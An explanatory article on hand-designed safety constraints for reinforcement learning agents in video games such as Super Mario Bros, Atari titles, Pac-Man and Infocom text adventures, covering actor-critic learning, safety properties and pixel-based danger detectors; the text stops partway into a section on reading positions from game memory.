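# Hand-designed safety constraints for reinforcement learning agents in video games

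## How an actor-critic agent learns a game, and why it keeps making fatal mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers often test agents on video games, where an agent may die thousands of times before it plays well. A hand-designed safety constraint is human knowledge about danger that a person builds into the agent or its training, so that the agent dies less often or never takes a forbidden action. It might be a rule that makes the character jump when an enemy comes near, or a penalty for standing at the edge of a pit.

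Many of the agents in these experiments are actor-critic agents, which have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. They die often, mostly because of how they learn.

### Super Mario Bros as a decision process

In Nintendo's Super Mario Bros, Mario runs right through a level until he reaches a flag. He dies if he walks into a Goomba (a small walking enemy) or a turtle, or falls into a pit. Folkers trained an actor-critic agent on the first level for a 2024 Groningen bachelor's thesis, *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*.

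To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe the game as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single frame of Mario doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't show whether he is rising or falling. Folkers therefore used four consecutive frames as one state, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The agent had two actions, "right" and "right and jump".

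The software that connects the game to the agent calculates the reward. In Kauten's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the agent gains reward when Mario moves right and loses it when he moves left. It also loses a little as the clock runs down and 15 when Mario dies. The software clips the total to between −15 and 15.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

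r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full amount. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. The critic learns these values. A state in which Mario is about to hit a Goomba has a low value even though nothing bad has happened yet.

### One step of learning

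Folkers used the simplest member of the family, one-step actor-critic, from the textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent draws an action from its policy, and the game returns a reward r and a new state s′. The agent then computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms estimate the return now that the agent has seen the result of its action. The last term is the critic's estimate from before the action. If the episode has ended, V(s′) is zero.

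This error also estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted for that state. The advantage is defined as Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The sum r + γV(s′) is a single sample of Q(s,a), and its accuracy depends on the critic's estimate of the value of s′.

Both parts learn from δ. The critic moves V(s) towards the new estimate by a fraction of δ. The actor moves its parameters θ a small step along δ∇ln π(a|s), which makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

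In an example with invented numbers, a Goomba stands just ahead of Mario, γ is 0.9, and the critic estimates the state's value at 20. The actor gives "right" a probability of 0.8 and "right and jump" 0.2. If Mario jumps, clears the Goomba, and receives a reward of 8 in a new state also valued at 20, then δ = 8 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 6, and jumping becomes more likely. If he runs on and dies, δ = −15 + 0 − 20 = −35. This is lower than the −15 reward for dying because death also cuts off the future reward that the critic had predicted.

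With a step size of 0.1, the critic lowers V(s) from 20 to 16.5. The actor stores a score for each action and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. With a step size of 0.02, the score for running falls by 0.02 × 35 × 0.2 = 0.14 and the score for jumping rises by the same amount, so the probability of running into the Goomba drops from 0.80 to 0.75.

The actor loss printed in Folkers has the opposite sign from the one in Sutton and Barto's algorithm, so a program that minimised it would make good actions less likely. Folkers reports that the policy collapsed and the agent barely learned, and attributes this to a poor fit between one-step actor-critic and the game. If the code used the same sign as the printed formula, that could partly explain the collapse and poor learning.

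### A3C, A2C and PPO

One-step learning has a weakness in games. Successive frames look alike, so successive updates push the network in similar directions. Three better-known algorithms change how the agent collects and uses its experience.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the game in parallel. Each copy updates a shared network without waiting for the others, and the advantage is computed from several consecutive rewards. A2C waits for every copy to finish its stretch of play, then makes one averaged update. OpenAI, which released an implementation of A2C, saw no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates had helped. PPO uses each batch of experience for several updates and clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive for large changes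 (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

The three methods are more closely related than their names suggest. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, showed that when PPO makes only one pass over the data, the ratio is exactly 1, the clipping has no effect and the gradient is the same as A2C's. They matched the remaining settings on a pole-balancing task, and after 3,000 steps the two programs had produced identical models. The family remains current, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers actor-critic methods, PPO and safe reinforcement learning among its main subjects.

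### Why trial and error cannot prevent the first death

All these algorithms learn from the advantage of actions that the agent has taken, so their data do not show how dangerous an untried action is. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that has no model with which to predict the game) will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A catastrophe here means an outcome that the designer has declared unacceptable, whatever the game's score. A network that has met one Goomba may recognise the next, but it has no such experience to help it with the first.

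García and Fernández (2015) also point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, so in a high-risk environment some knowledge must come from outside the agent.

That explains one death. Several other features of the algorithm explain the thousands that follow.

The agent learns in small steps. In the example above, one death left Mario with a 75 percent chance of making the same mistake. If he kept dying in that state and learned nothing else, the probability of running would not fall below one half until the fifth death.

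The probability of a fatal action also never reaches zero, because softmax gives every action some chance. Mnih and colleagues added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, to stop the agent from settling too early on a poor habit, but this bonus also helps to keep fatal actions among those the agent tries. If the chance of a fatal action is one in a thousand at each dangerous moment, the chance of at least one death over a thousand such moments is 63 percent.

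The delay between a mistake and the death it causes also slows learning. If Mario jumps too early, he lands in the pit several steps later. One-step learning first lowers the value of the last state before the death, then works back to the bad jump one state at a time over repeated attempts. Until then, the agent reduces the probability of whatever Mario was doing in mid-air, even though it made no difference. Using returns over several steps, as A3C does, shortens this process but does not eliminate it. Networks can also lose what they have learned about a danger, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

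Saunders and colleagues counted catastrophes in three Atari games, having declared one outcome in each game catastrophic. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in every game. In Pong, the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the ordinary game does not discourage, so the agent had no reason to stop. Space Invaders and Road Runner did discourage the forbidden outcomes, but the agents never became good enough to learn to avoid them.

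### Safe, critical and fatal states

An agent can prevent a death only by acting before it becomes unavoidable, which requires classifying states by whether the agent can still escape. Folkers uses three classes. In a safe state, the agent faces no threat. In a critical state, it is in danger but can still get back to safety, as when Mario runs towards a Goomba with time to jump. In a fatal state, it can no longer get back to safety. Mario is in a fatal state once he has fallen too far into a pit to reach either edge, even though he is still alive and the agent has not yet received the death penalty.

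The scheme goes back to work on industrial plants by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008). *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* uses slightly different terms, applying "fatal" to transitions and actions. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold, and an action is fatal if it has any chance of causing such a transition. A state is "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee escape from it; Folkers calls such a state fatal. A critical state is not supercritical but offers at least one action that is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state.

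The two versions agree in a game without chance, but the one from Hans and colleagues is stricter when chance is involved. A state from which Mario would survive 99 times in 100 under the best play counts as supercritical, because survival isn't guaranteed.

In Hans and colleagues' test case, a simplified gas turbine, the current reward is a poor guide to danger. The agent controls the fuel and tries to get high output without letting a damaging vibration build up. Many states with a good reward were supercritical, meaning the vibration would grow whatever the agent did next. Hans and colleagues add that an agent can explore safely only if a safe policy exists and the agent starts in a safe state.

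### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into two families. One family changes what the agent optimises. The agent might seek the best worst case, a balance between return and risk, or the highest return that keeps some other quantity within a limit, rather than simply the highest average return. In an example they borrow, one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another has 310 + 2γ for both. An ordinary agent picks the first policy for its higher average, but a cautious agent picks the second because giving up one point of average return avoids a possible loss of more than 260.

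The other family of methods keeps the agent's goal the same but changes how it explores. The agent may use a measure of risk to guide its exploration, or it may draw on outside knowledge such as a good starting point, recorded demonstrations, or advice from a teacher. The teacher need not be an expert and can be a simple controller. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two families overlap, because an agent with a different goal will also explore differently.

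The choice matters because safety during training and safety of the finished agent are separate aims. García and Fernández include both in their definition of the field. Methods that change the goal mostly serve the finished agent. According to Fraunhofer's *Machine Learning* page, such methods may leave the agent unprotected while it trains, and many of them expect it to pass through unsafe states on the way to a safe policy. Saunders and colleagues count an agent as safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, and Folkers also judges an agent by how safely it learns.

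Preventing deaths during training does not ensure that an agent learns to avoid danger, and an agent that died ten thousand times in training may still end up careful. If a rule has always pulled an agent away from Goombas, the agent may never have been killed by one, but its actor may not have learned to avoid them. The agent could then start dying as soon as someone removes the rule.

### Where a person's knowledge can enter

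"Hand-designed" means that a person supplies the knowledge of what is dangerous, so the agent does not have to discover it by dying. Games are well suited to studying such knowledge because they restart immediately and easily produce large amounts of experience. A death in a game also harms nobody, whereas a helicopter that crashes while learning is destroyed. Mario's software provides his coordinates at every step, which makes distances to threats easier to compute. This convenience also limits how far the results generalise. Saunders and colleagues caution that hand-written programs for recognising danger do not scale to complex domains where accidents take many forms.

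A designer can add such knowledge at four points in the agent's loop:

- At the input, the designer gives the agent facts that it would otherwise have to work out from pixels. Folkers describes a Mario agent from 2012, by Liao, Yi and Yang, that received a grid marking which zones of the screen held enemies.
- At the reward, the designer adds penalties or bonuses to those of the game, for instance a penalty that grows as Mario gets closer to a threat.
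- At the action, a rule blocks or replaces what the actor has chosen. Abdul Aziz, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Super Mario Bros using Heuristics*, another Groningen bachelor's thesis of 2024, used predefined actions that take over when danger passes a threshold. Shields, which usually rely on a model of the game, work here too.
- At the controller, a second policy takes charge in critical states and hands back control afterwards. Folkers built a backup policy of this kind, with a reward of its own that put distance from threats ahead of progress through the level.

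Knowledge added to the input or the reward only helps the agent learn, so it will still die while learning. A rule applied to the action can prevent even the first death if it detects the danger in time and its replacement action is safe. A backup policy can do so only if it can already escape the danger. Hans and colleagues suggested using a plant's existing controller as the backup where it acts safely, and otherwise learning a backup policy from recorded data. An untrained backup policy that has to learn from its own mistakes has the same problem as the agent it is supposed to protect.

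## Deciding what the agent must never do

Whichever of these four points a designer uses, they have to decide which situations are unacceptable and describe them exactly enough for code to check. An instruction like "play safely" is too vague for a program to recognise what it should prevent.

### A label for every state

A safety property is a statement that sorts every state of the game into safe or unsafe. In mathematical terms it is a labelling function,

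L: S → {safe, unsafe}

where S is the set of all states. An agent satisfies the property if it never reaches an unsafe state. A high score doesn't guarantee this. Researchers usually report an agent's average score, and an agent that dies in one game out of a hundred can have an excellent average. That one death still violates the property "never lose a life".

Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 such properties for games on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. They put the number of games at 31 in their introduction and at 30 where they describe the properties. Some properties, such as not losing a life, apply to many games. Others belong to a single game:

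- In Assault, a shooting game, the player's gun must not overheat. It does so after too many shots in a short time, and the player loses a life.
- In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the player must not step off the court.
- In Bowling, the player must not miss all the pins.

Giacobbe and colleagues computed the labels from the life counter, the score and the picture on the screen. In Boxing, a player loses by knockout after taking 100 hits, so their code added up the lost points and labelled the state unsafe at −100. Overheating in Assault has the same penalty as any other death, so the code had to examine the pixels. Pixel-based labels took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

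Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties "highly subjective". For example, another of their Bowling properties classifies every failure to score a strike as unsafe, so satisfying it requires near-perfect play. A designer can therefore express any requirement as a safety property, even one that has little to do with danger.

### Shallow and minimal properties

Some properties are much easier to satisfy than others. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if recent actions cause every violation. More exactly, whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state, it must have had a safe strategy at some point in the previous ten frames (about a sixth of a second). The overheating property is shallow because the agent can stop firing just before the gun overheats, and the Double Dunk property is shallow because a player near the line can turn back.

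A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to reach even 10 percent of the human reference score. An agent that violates a minimal property can't really play the game.

A minimal property is not always shallow. In bowling, avoiding throws that miss all the pins is a minimal property, because a player who keeps missing scores almost nothing. But the throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of video frames before the ball passes the pins, and the game is in a fatal state, as defined in the previous section, for all of that time.

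### What trained agents do without rules

Giacobbe and colleagues checked whether good players satisfied the properties anyway. They tested seven agents trained with five algorithms: A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow. Only A3C is an actor-critic method, while the others learn a value for each action.

Once started, an Atari game has no randomness, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Researchers often add variety by letting the game run for a random number of frames before the agent takes over. Giacobbe and colleagues tried 30 such delays for every agent and game. The agents were also deterministic, so each delay led to only one possible run, and the 30 runs covered everything that could happen in this test. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs stayed free of unsafe states.

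Testing seven agents against 43 properties gave 301 checks, of which the agents passed 72, or 24 percent. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties. Only four properties held for all seven agents. Three of those were minimal, as one would expect, since agents that train for score have to learn whatever the score depends on. Some agents satisfied properties that people find hard, such as never dying, but every agent let its gun overheat in Assault, which a beginner could avoid by pausing.

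Safety and score had a correlation of 0.69. But when Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield that looks a few steps ahead, the safer agents scored only marginally higher on average. They suggest that training doesn't remove the violations because the agent has little to gain from avoiding them.

Most checks ended with either all 30 runs safe or none, so the failures were mostly consistent rather than due to chance. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 72 passes out of 301. The audit tested only 30 delays, far fewer than the possible runs of a game with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. The five algorithms date from 2013 to 2018, so the results don't show how newer agents would behave.

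### Why a last-moment rule needs a catastrophe that is still avoidable

Saunders and colleagues made a similar distinction when they chose the catastrophes for their experiment, in which a human overseer blocked an agent's dangerous actions. They call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can prevent it by changing course just before it happens. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

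Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes. Besides the Pong zone, they chose two others: the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. In Road Runner the bird dies mainly by touching the Coyote that chases it, and on the first level it can easily run away. The overseer therefore didn't need to be good at the games, but only had to see a catastrophe coming and pick an action that averted it.

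The same restriction applies to any rule that acts at the last moment, including one written in code. Suppose the agent's last chance to escape comes d frames before the catastrophe, and the rule reacts w frames before it. If w is at least d, the agent is still in a critical state and the right action will save it. Otherwise, the state is already fatal and no action can help. d is a few frames for stepping off the court in Double Dunk but hundreds for missing the pins in Bowling, so the Bowling rule needs to react earlier, not choose a better replacement action.

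A designer can sometimes get around this by forbidding an earlier event. In Bowling, the property could label a release from a bad position as unsafe, instead of the miss that follows. The agent can avoid a bad release at the last moment. But the designer then has to know which throws will miss, which takes a kind of skill the human overseer didn't need. If the designer is cautious, the rule will also forbid some throws that would have hit.

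Locally avoidable is also a slightly weaker condition than shallow. It requires only that the agent can escape the immediate catastrophe, while shallow requires a strategy that remains safe afterwards. For example, Mario can avoid a Goomba by jumping over it at the last moment, but then land in a pit.

### One forbidden outcome in Super Mario Bros

*Towards Human-Level Safe Reinforcement Learning in Atari Library* (Afriyadi and Utomo, 2023) reports an experiment on the pits in Super Mario Bros, which is not an Atari game despite the paper's title. The agent was a Double DQN, which has no actor.

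Afriyadi and Utomo defined falling into a pit as the only catastrophe. They studied agents that had trained for 100,000 steps to find out how such a fall appears in the game's data. They decided to record a fall when the game marks Mario as dying or dead and his vertical coordinate is below 250 pixels, both at once. This test can be used to count pit deaths, but it detects a fall too late for the agent to prevent it.

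One set of agents trained on the ordinary reward, and the other received a penalty for unsafe actions. Afriyadi and Utomo tested an agent from each set over 100 episodes after several lengths of training:

| Training steps | Agent | Pit deaths | Other failures | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | ordinary | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| 1 million | with penalty | 24 | 76 | 0 |
| 5 million | ordinary | 24 | 29 | 47 |
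| 5 million | with penalty | 18 | 64 | 18 |
| 10 million | ordinary | 18 | 20 | 62 |
| 10 million | with penalty | 2 | 27 | 71 |

After 10 million steps, the penalty appears successful. The agent with the penalty had 16 fewer pit deaths than the ordinary agent, although it had seven more failures of other kinds. After 5 million steps, it fell into pits slightly less often than the ordinary agent but completed far fewer levels, because it had more than twice as many other failures. Counting only pit deaths would make the agent with the penalty look safer at both points.

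Some of the other failures may not have been deaths. The code put every failure outside a pit into this category, and several of the episodes Afriyadi and Utomo print ended after exactly 1,003 steps, which suggests a time limit. An agent that stops in front of a pit until time runs out will also lower the number of pit deaths. The comparison seems to use one trained agent per row, so chance in training may explain some of the differences.

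### Rules that protect others

All these properties protect the player or its score. A designer may also forbid actions that harm another character or break a norm, even though the game rewards them. An agent that obeys such a constraint scores fewer points.

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tried this with Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches him. After he eats one of two special capsules, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. Noothigattu and colleagues banned eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score in their maze from about 2,170 to 1,370.

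The agent learned from examples of good behaviour instead of a written rule. The researchers first trained a demonstrator with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then recorded 100 of its games, replacing 3 percent of its actions with random ones to imitate human error. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from these games a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The function's weights were −971 for eating a ghost, −234 for losing the game, +55 for winning and +3 for eating a dot.

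Noothigattu and colleagues used this function to train a ghost-sparing policy, which averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A second policy, trained on the ordinary reward, averaged 1,676 points. A third component chose between the two policies at every step, and a setting between 0 and 1 determined how much weight it gave the ban on eating ghosts. The agent ate many ghosts with the setting at 0.215 or lower and almost none above 0.22. At moderate values, the component used the ghost-sparing policy whenever a ghost was scared and the ordinary policy the rest of the time. This makes sense, because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only while they are scared.

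People still did much of this design. The demonstrator's penalty for eating ghosts already encoded the ban. Noothigattu and colleagues also chose the four quantities the learning algorithm would consider, including the number of ghosts eaten, so the algorithm only had to learn how much weight to give that number. It learned a strong preference rather than an absolute rule, since the agent still ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game, or three in the 100 test games.

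The game itself also provides no moral reason to spare ghosts. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the idea is presumably that Pac-Man behaves ethically insofar as he doesn't eat them. The method would have worked the same way if the designers had forbidden him to turn left instead.

A flat ban is the simplest kind of norm, but many real norms have exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes a supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2021 to reason about such norms. The supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and prohibitions in which one rule can override another. The 2022 paper makes compliance a separate objective that the agent learns alongside the game's own goal. In Pac-Man, a more complex set of norms produced the same behaviour as the flat ban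 that researchers in this line of work call "vegan" Pac-Man.

Text games offer many more ways to do wrong. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. A team of students learned the games' programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code. They marked every morally significant event as good or bad, noted whether it affected the player or others, and rated its degree from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An event qualified if it was significant under at least one of several moral traditions, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

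The games' own rewards are a poor guide to moral behavior. When Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2 percent of the rewarded actions were marked immoral. One game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the marks for measuring agents rather than training them. To steer the agent, they used a language model trained to judge short descriptions of actions. The agent, which again had no actor, estimated a value for each possible command. If the model's score for a command passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from its value, which in practice ruled the command out. They also tried the human marks in place of the model's judgement, and tested a penalty of 0.5 after each immoral action instead of the ban:

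| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban based on the language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty based on the human marks | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban based on the human marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The language model reduced immorality by 39 percent. (The text of the paper gives 64 percent, which doesn't match the paper's averages.) With the human marks, the ban worked far better than the penalty, although Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a penalty has the advantage of coming after the action, when the consequences are known. The language model classified little more than the command itself, and it scored only 63.4 percent on a hard test of moral judgement. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so a newer one might come closer to the human marks.

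The last column needs more caution. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the guidance didn't harm the agent's performance, but no agent earned even 4 percent of the available points. The experts' walkthroughs, which take few unnecessary immoral actions, earned all the points and had an immorality of 14.12 per episode, so finishing these games seems to require some wrongdoing. A ban that doesn't lower an agent's score early in a game could still prevent it from finishing.

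### Missing rules and rules that forbid too much

Gaps in a list of forbidden behaviors are hard to notice until the agent does something that nobody thought to forbid. Giacobbe and colleagues specify 43 properties for about 30 games, fewer than two per game on average, so an agent could satisfy them all and still behave badly.

A broad property such as "never lose a life" covers every cause of death, including those the designer hasn't imagined. But obeying it can require excellent play, and a last-moment rule often can't enforce it. A narrow property such as "never let the gun overheat" is easy to enforce but covers only one cause. A designer who relies on last-moment rules therefore needs many narrow ones, and has to think of each in advance.

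Hendrycks and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reading the source code, which contains everything that can happen in a game. That took a team six months, and designers don't always have the source code. Reading the code also didn't settle what counts as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that moral norms change over time and differ across cultures, and they strongly discourage using their scheme in deployed systems.

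A list can also forbid too much. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through the defensive barriers and attack from behind it. Saunders and colleagues chose a rule against ever shooting the barriers, which prohibits this tactic. Their agent didn't appear to use the tactic, and the rule didn't harm its performance, but it might have limited a stronger player.

Designers are less likely to notice that a rule forbids a good tactic than that a rule is missing, because a missing rule eventually leads to a death or some other bad outcome. The agent never gets to use the forbidden tactic, so its games contain no sign of what it could have gained. Training a second agent without the rule can reveal the loss, provided that this agent is good enough to discover the tactic. In Pac-Man, Noothigattu and colleagues could calculate the loss from the ban directly because the maze has a known number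 of dots and ghosts, but few games are simple enough for this.

Rules can also conflict, so that every available action breaks one of them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* discusses a design that ranks all values in a strict order, including the agent's own goal. A lower value then matters only when the higher ones don't favour either option. Weights are more flexible, but they also imply a ranking. The weights in Noothigattu and colleagues' learned reward make eating one ghost about four times as bad as losing the game. That hardly matters in Pac-Man, where a scared ghost can't kill the player. In a game where the player sometimes had to harm another character to survive, an agent with those weights would tend to let itself die.

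## Detecting danger from the screen or the game's memory

To apply a rule during play, a program has to locate the threats. A danger detector is code that does this using the screen or the game's memory. If the detector misses a threat, any rule that depends on detecting that threat has no effect.

Three bachelor's students at Groningen who shared a supervisor wrote danger detectors for Super Mario Bros: Folkers, Abdul Aziz and Milenov, in *Incorporating a Distance Metric to Induce Safe Behavior in Super Mario Bros* (2024). None of them reported how often their detector was wrong, so their theses are more useful for learning how to build a detector than for judging how well one works.

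### What the agent and the detector receive

Folkers, Abdul Aziz and Milenov all used Kauten's software, which runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. It offers four versions of the graphics, from the original (v0) to one reduced to rectangles (v3). Folkers and Abdul Aziz chose v2, which is less simplified than v3. Folkers found v0 and v1 slower and couldn't detect Goombas in v3. Milenov kept the original graphics.

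A frame is 240 pixels high and 256 wide, according to MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, which documents a variant of the environment. Before the agent receives the frames, designers usually convert them to greyscale, shrink them to 84 by 84 pixels and stack them, as Folkers did. Folkers and Abdul Aziz also used frame skipping, which runs the game for four frames between the agent's decisions and adds up the rewards. PyTorch's Mario tutorial uses the same steps.

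These steps save computation but make detection harder. The console draws about 60 frames a second, so with a four-frame skip the program checks for danger only about 15 times a second. Converting to grey can make two different colours look the same, and shrinking the frame reduces a character 16 pixels wide to about five. A designer can avoid the last two problems by running the detector on the original frame and giving the reduced one only to the agent. Folkers ran the detector on the reduced frame. Milenov used full-size grey frames and does not mention frame skipping.

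### Finding Goombas and pits

Milenov and Abdul Aziz used template matching, a standard method in computer vision. The program slides a small picture of a Goomba, the template, across the frame and computes at every position how similar the pixels are. One common measure is a correlation:

s = Σ T′F′ / √(ΣT′² × ΣF′²)

Here T′ is the brightness of each template pixel minus the template's average, and F′ is the same for the patch of the frame under the template. The sums run over all the template's pixels. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated patch scores about 0.

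Milenov accepted a match when its similarity exceeded 0.4. The thesis doesn't specify the similarity measure, but 0.4 would be lenient on the scale above. It would catch some partly hidden Goombas but also accept some things that only resemble one. The detector searched only the first of the four stacked frames. Stacks usually run from oldest to newest, and if this one did, the detected positions were three frames out of date.

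Folkers used colour masking instead, after noticing that a Goomba's feet have a shade of grey that hardly anything else on the screen shares. The detector works as follows:

1. Crop the 84×84 frame by removing the 11 rows of ground at the bottom and 24 rows of sky at the top.
2. Set every pixel to zero unless its brightness lies between 0.76 and 0.77, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Only three of the 256 possible grey levels fall in this range.
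3. Keep a remaining pixel only if it has a neighbour directly to its left or right. The blurred edges of bushes contain the same shade, but only in single pixels or vertical pairs.
4. Compute the distance from Mario to every Goomba found and keep the smallest.

A pit has no picture to match, so the code searched for missing ground. It took the top two rows of the ground to the right of Mario and subtracted the ground's brightness, 0.4863, from each pixel. The result is zero wherever the ground is unbroken, so the first nonzero pixel marks the near edge of a pit.

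Both tests depend on exact shades. Folkers notes that the colours change between levels, so a designer would have to find new values for levels that look different.

### Measuring the distance

Kauten's software doesn't report the enemies' coordinates as it does Mario's, so the three students had to find the enemies in the picture.

Milenov measured only the horizontal distance, |x_Mario − x_Goomba|. Folkers used the Euclidean distance, which is the length of a straight line between the two:

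√((x_Mario − x_threat)² + (y_Mario − y_threat)²)

If a Goomba walks on a platform 3 pixels ahead of Mario and 30 pixels above him, the horizontal distance is 3 and the Euclidean distance is just over 30. The horizontal measure would falsely signal danger, and Milenov suggests the Euclidean one as an improvement. But Euclidean distance doesn't reflect direction, so a Goomba 10 pixels behind Mario counts the same as one 10 pixels ahead, even though Mario is running away from the one behind. Neither measure accounts for speed.

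### How early the rule must act

The designer also has to choose a trigger distance, below which the rule takes effect. Abdul Aziz tested a range of distances in a grid search, running 1,000 episodes for each. A distance of 7.5 resulted in the fewest deaths.

Folkers recorded a sequence of button presses that steered Mario past a threat, and replayed it when the threat came within a set distance. Folkers raised this distance from 7 pixels until the escape never failed, which took 20 pixels.

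The difference between Abdul Aziz's 7.5 and Folkers's 20 pixels doesn't show that 20 is too cautious or 7.5 too risky. Abdul Aziz doesn't give the unit, the distance formula or the size of the reduced frame, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale. Abdul Aziz's rule also covered only Goombas, while Folkers needed one distance that worked for pits too. The two searches also had different aims. Abdul Aziz looked for the value with the fewest deaths in 1,000 episodes, but that value can still allow many deaths, and the count depends partly on luck and on how far the agent got. Folkers looked for a distance at which a good escape always worked, which shows that an escape was possible from 20 pixels, but not that an agent still learning to escape would manage it.

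Folkers's figure may also be slightly off. The code multiplied Mario's horizontal position by 0.35, which is the right factor for shrinking 240 pixels to 84. But the frame is 256 pixels wide, so the factor should be 0.33. In the middle of the screen, this error puts Mario almost three pixels too far to the right, so threats ahead of him seem nearer than they are.

An illustrative calculation shows what determines the smallest usable distance. Let c be the closing speed in pixels per frame, s the number of frames between checks, and r the number of frames Mario needs to jump clear. Let w be the distance at which the two characters touch, and e the largest error in the measured distance. In the worst case, the Goomba crosses the trigger distance just after a check, so s frames pass before the detector registers it. The trigger distance must then be at least

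d = c(s + r) + w + e

Suppose Mario runs at 2.5 pixels per frame towards a Goomba that approaches at 0.5, so c = 3. Let s = 4, r = 8, w = 12 and e = 3. These numbers are invented, not measured from the game. Then d = 3 × 12 + 12 + 3 = 51 pixels in the original frame, or about 17 in the reduced one. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Situation | Original frame | 84×84 frame |
|---|---|---|
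| Mario runs, a check every 4 frames | 51 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Mario walks, so c = 2 | 39 pixels | 13 pixels |
| A check every frame | 42 pixels | 14 pixels |
| The detector misses the Goomba once | 63 pixels | 21 pixels |

A fixed trigger distance has to be long enough for the fastest approach, so the rule acts too early whenever Mario is slower, and a jump that starts too early may end right in front of the Goomba. A designer could instead trigger the rule based on the time left before contact, but then the detector would have to compare successive frames to estimate speed.

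### Missed threats and false alarms

A detector can miss a threat or report one that isn't there. In template matching, raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

Mario can survive a single missed check. In the example above, it delays detection by four frames, which a larger trigger distance can make up for. But misses tend to come in a row, leaving Mario with no more protection than an agent without the rule, because whatever hides a Goomba in one frame will probably still hide it in the next.

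False alarms are less dramatic but can be numerous, because most frames contain no nearby threat. Suppose a detector checks 500 frames in an episode and a Goomba is close in 20 of them. If the detector catches 95 percent of those and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the rest, it produces 19 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. Each false alarm can make Mario jump needlessly, perhaps into a pit. If the alarm triggers a penalty instead, the agent loses reward for a harmless action.

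A better threshold can't help with threats the designer left out. Folkers's detector covered Goombas and pits but not turtles, and the other two theses covered only Goombas. None of the rules took effect near a turtle, so the agent could learn about turtles only by dying.

A detector that recognizes only Goombas can also mislead the agent. Milenov fed the distance to the Goomba into the network as extra information and substituted a very large number when the detector found none. The network therefore received the same value beside a turtle as on empty ground. An override could similarly make Mario jump over a Goomba and into a turtle. Milenov counted deaths from turtles and falls as well as from Goombas, so even a perfect Goomba detector might not have brought the total to zero. The thesis recommends adding turtles, cliffs and groups of Goombas to the signal.

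### Reading positions from memory

A game stores its characters' positions in the console's memory, which an emulator lets other programs read. The hard part is finding out which bytes hold which position.

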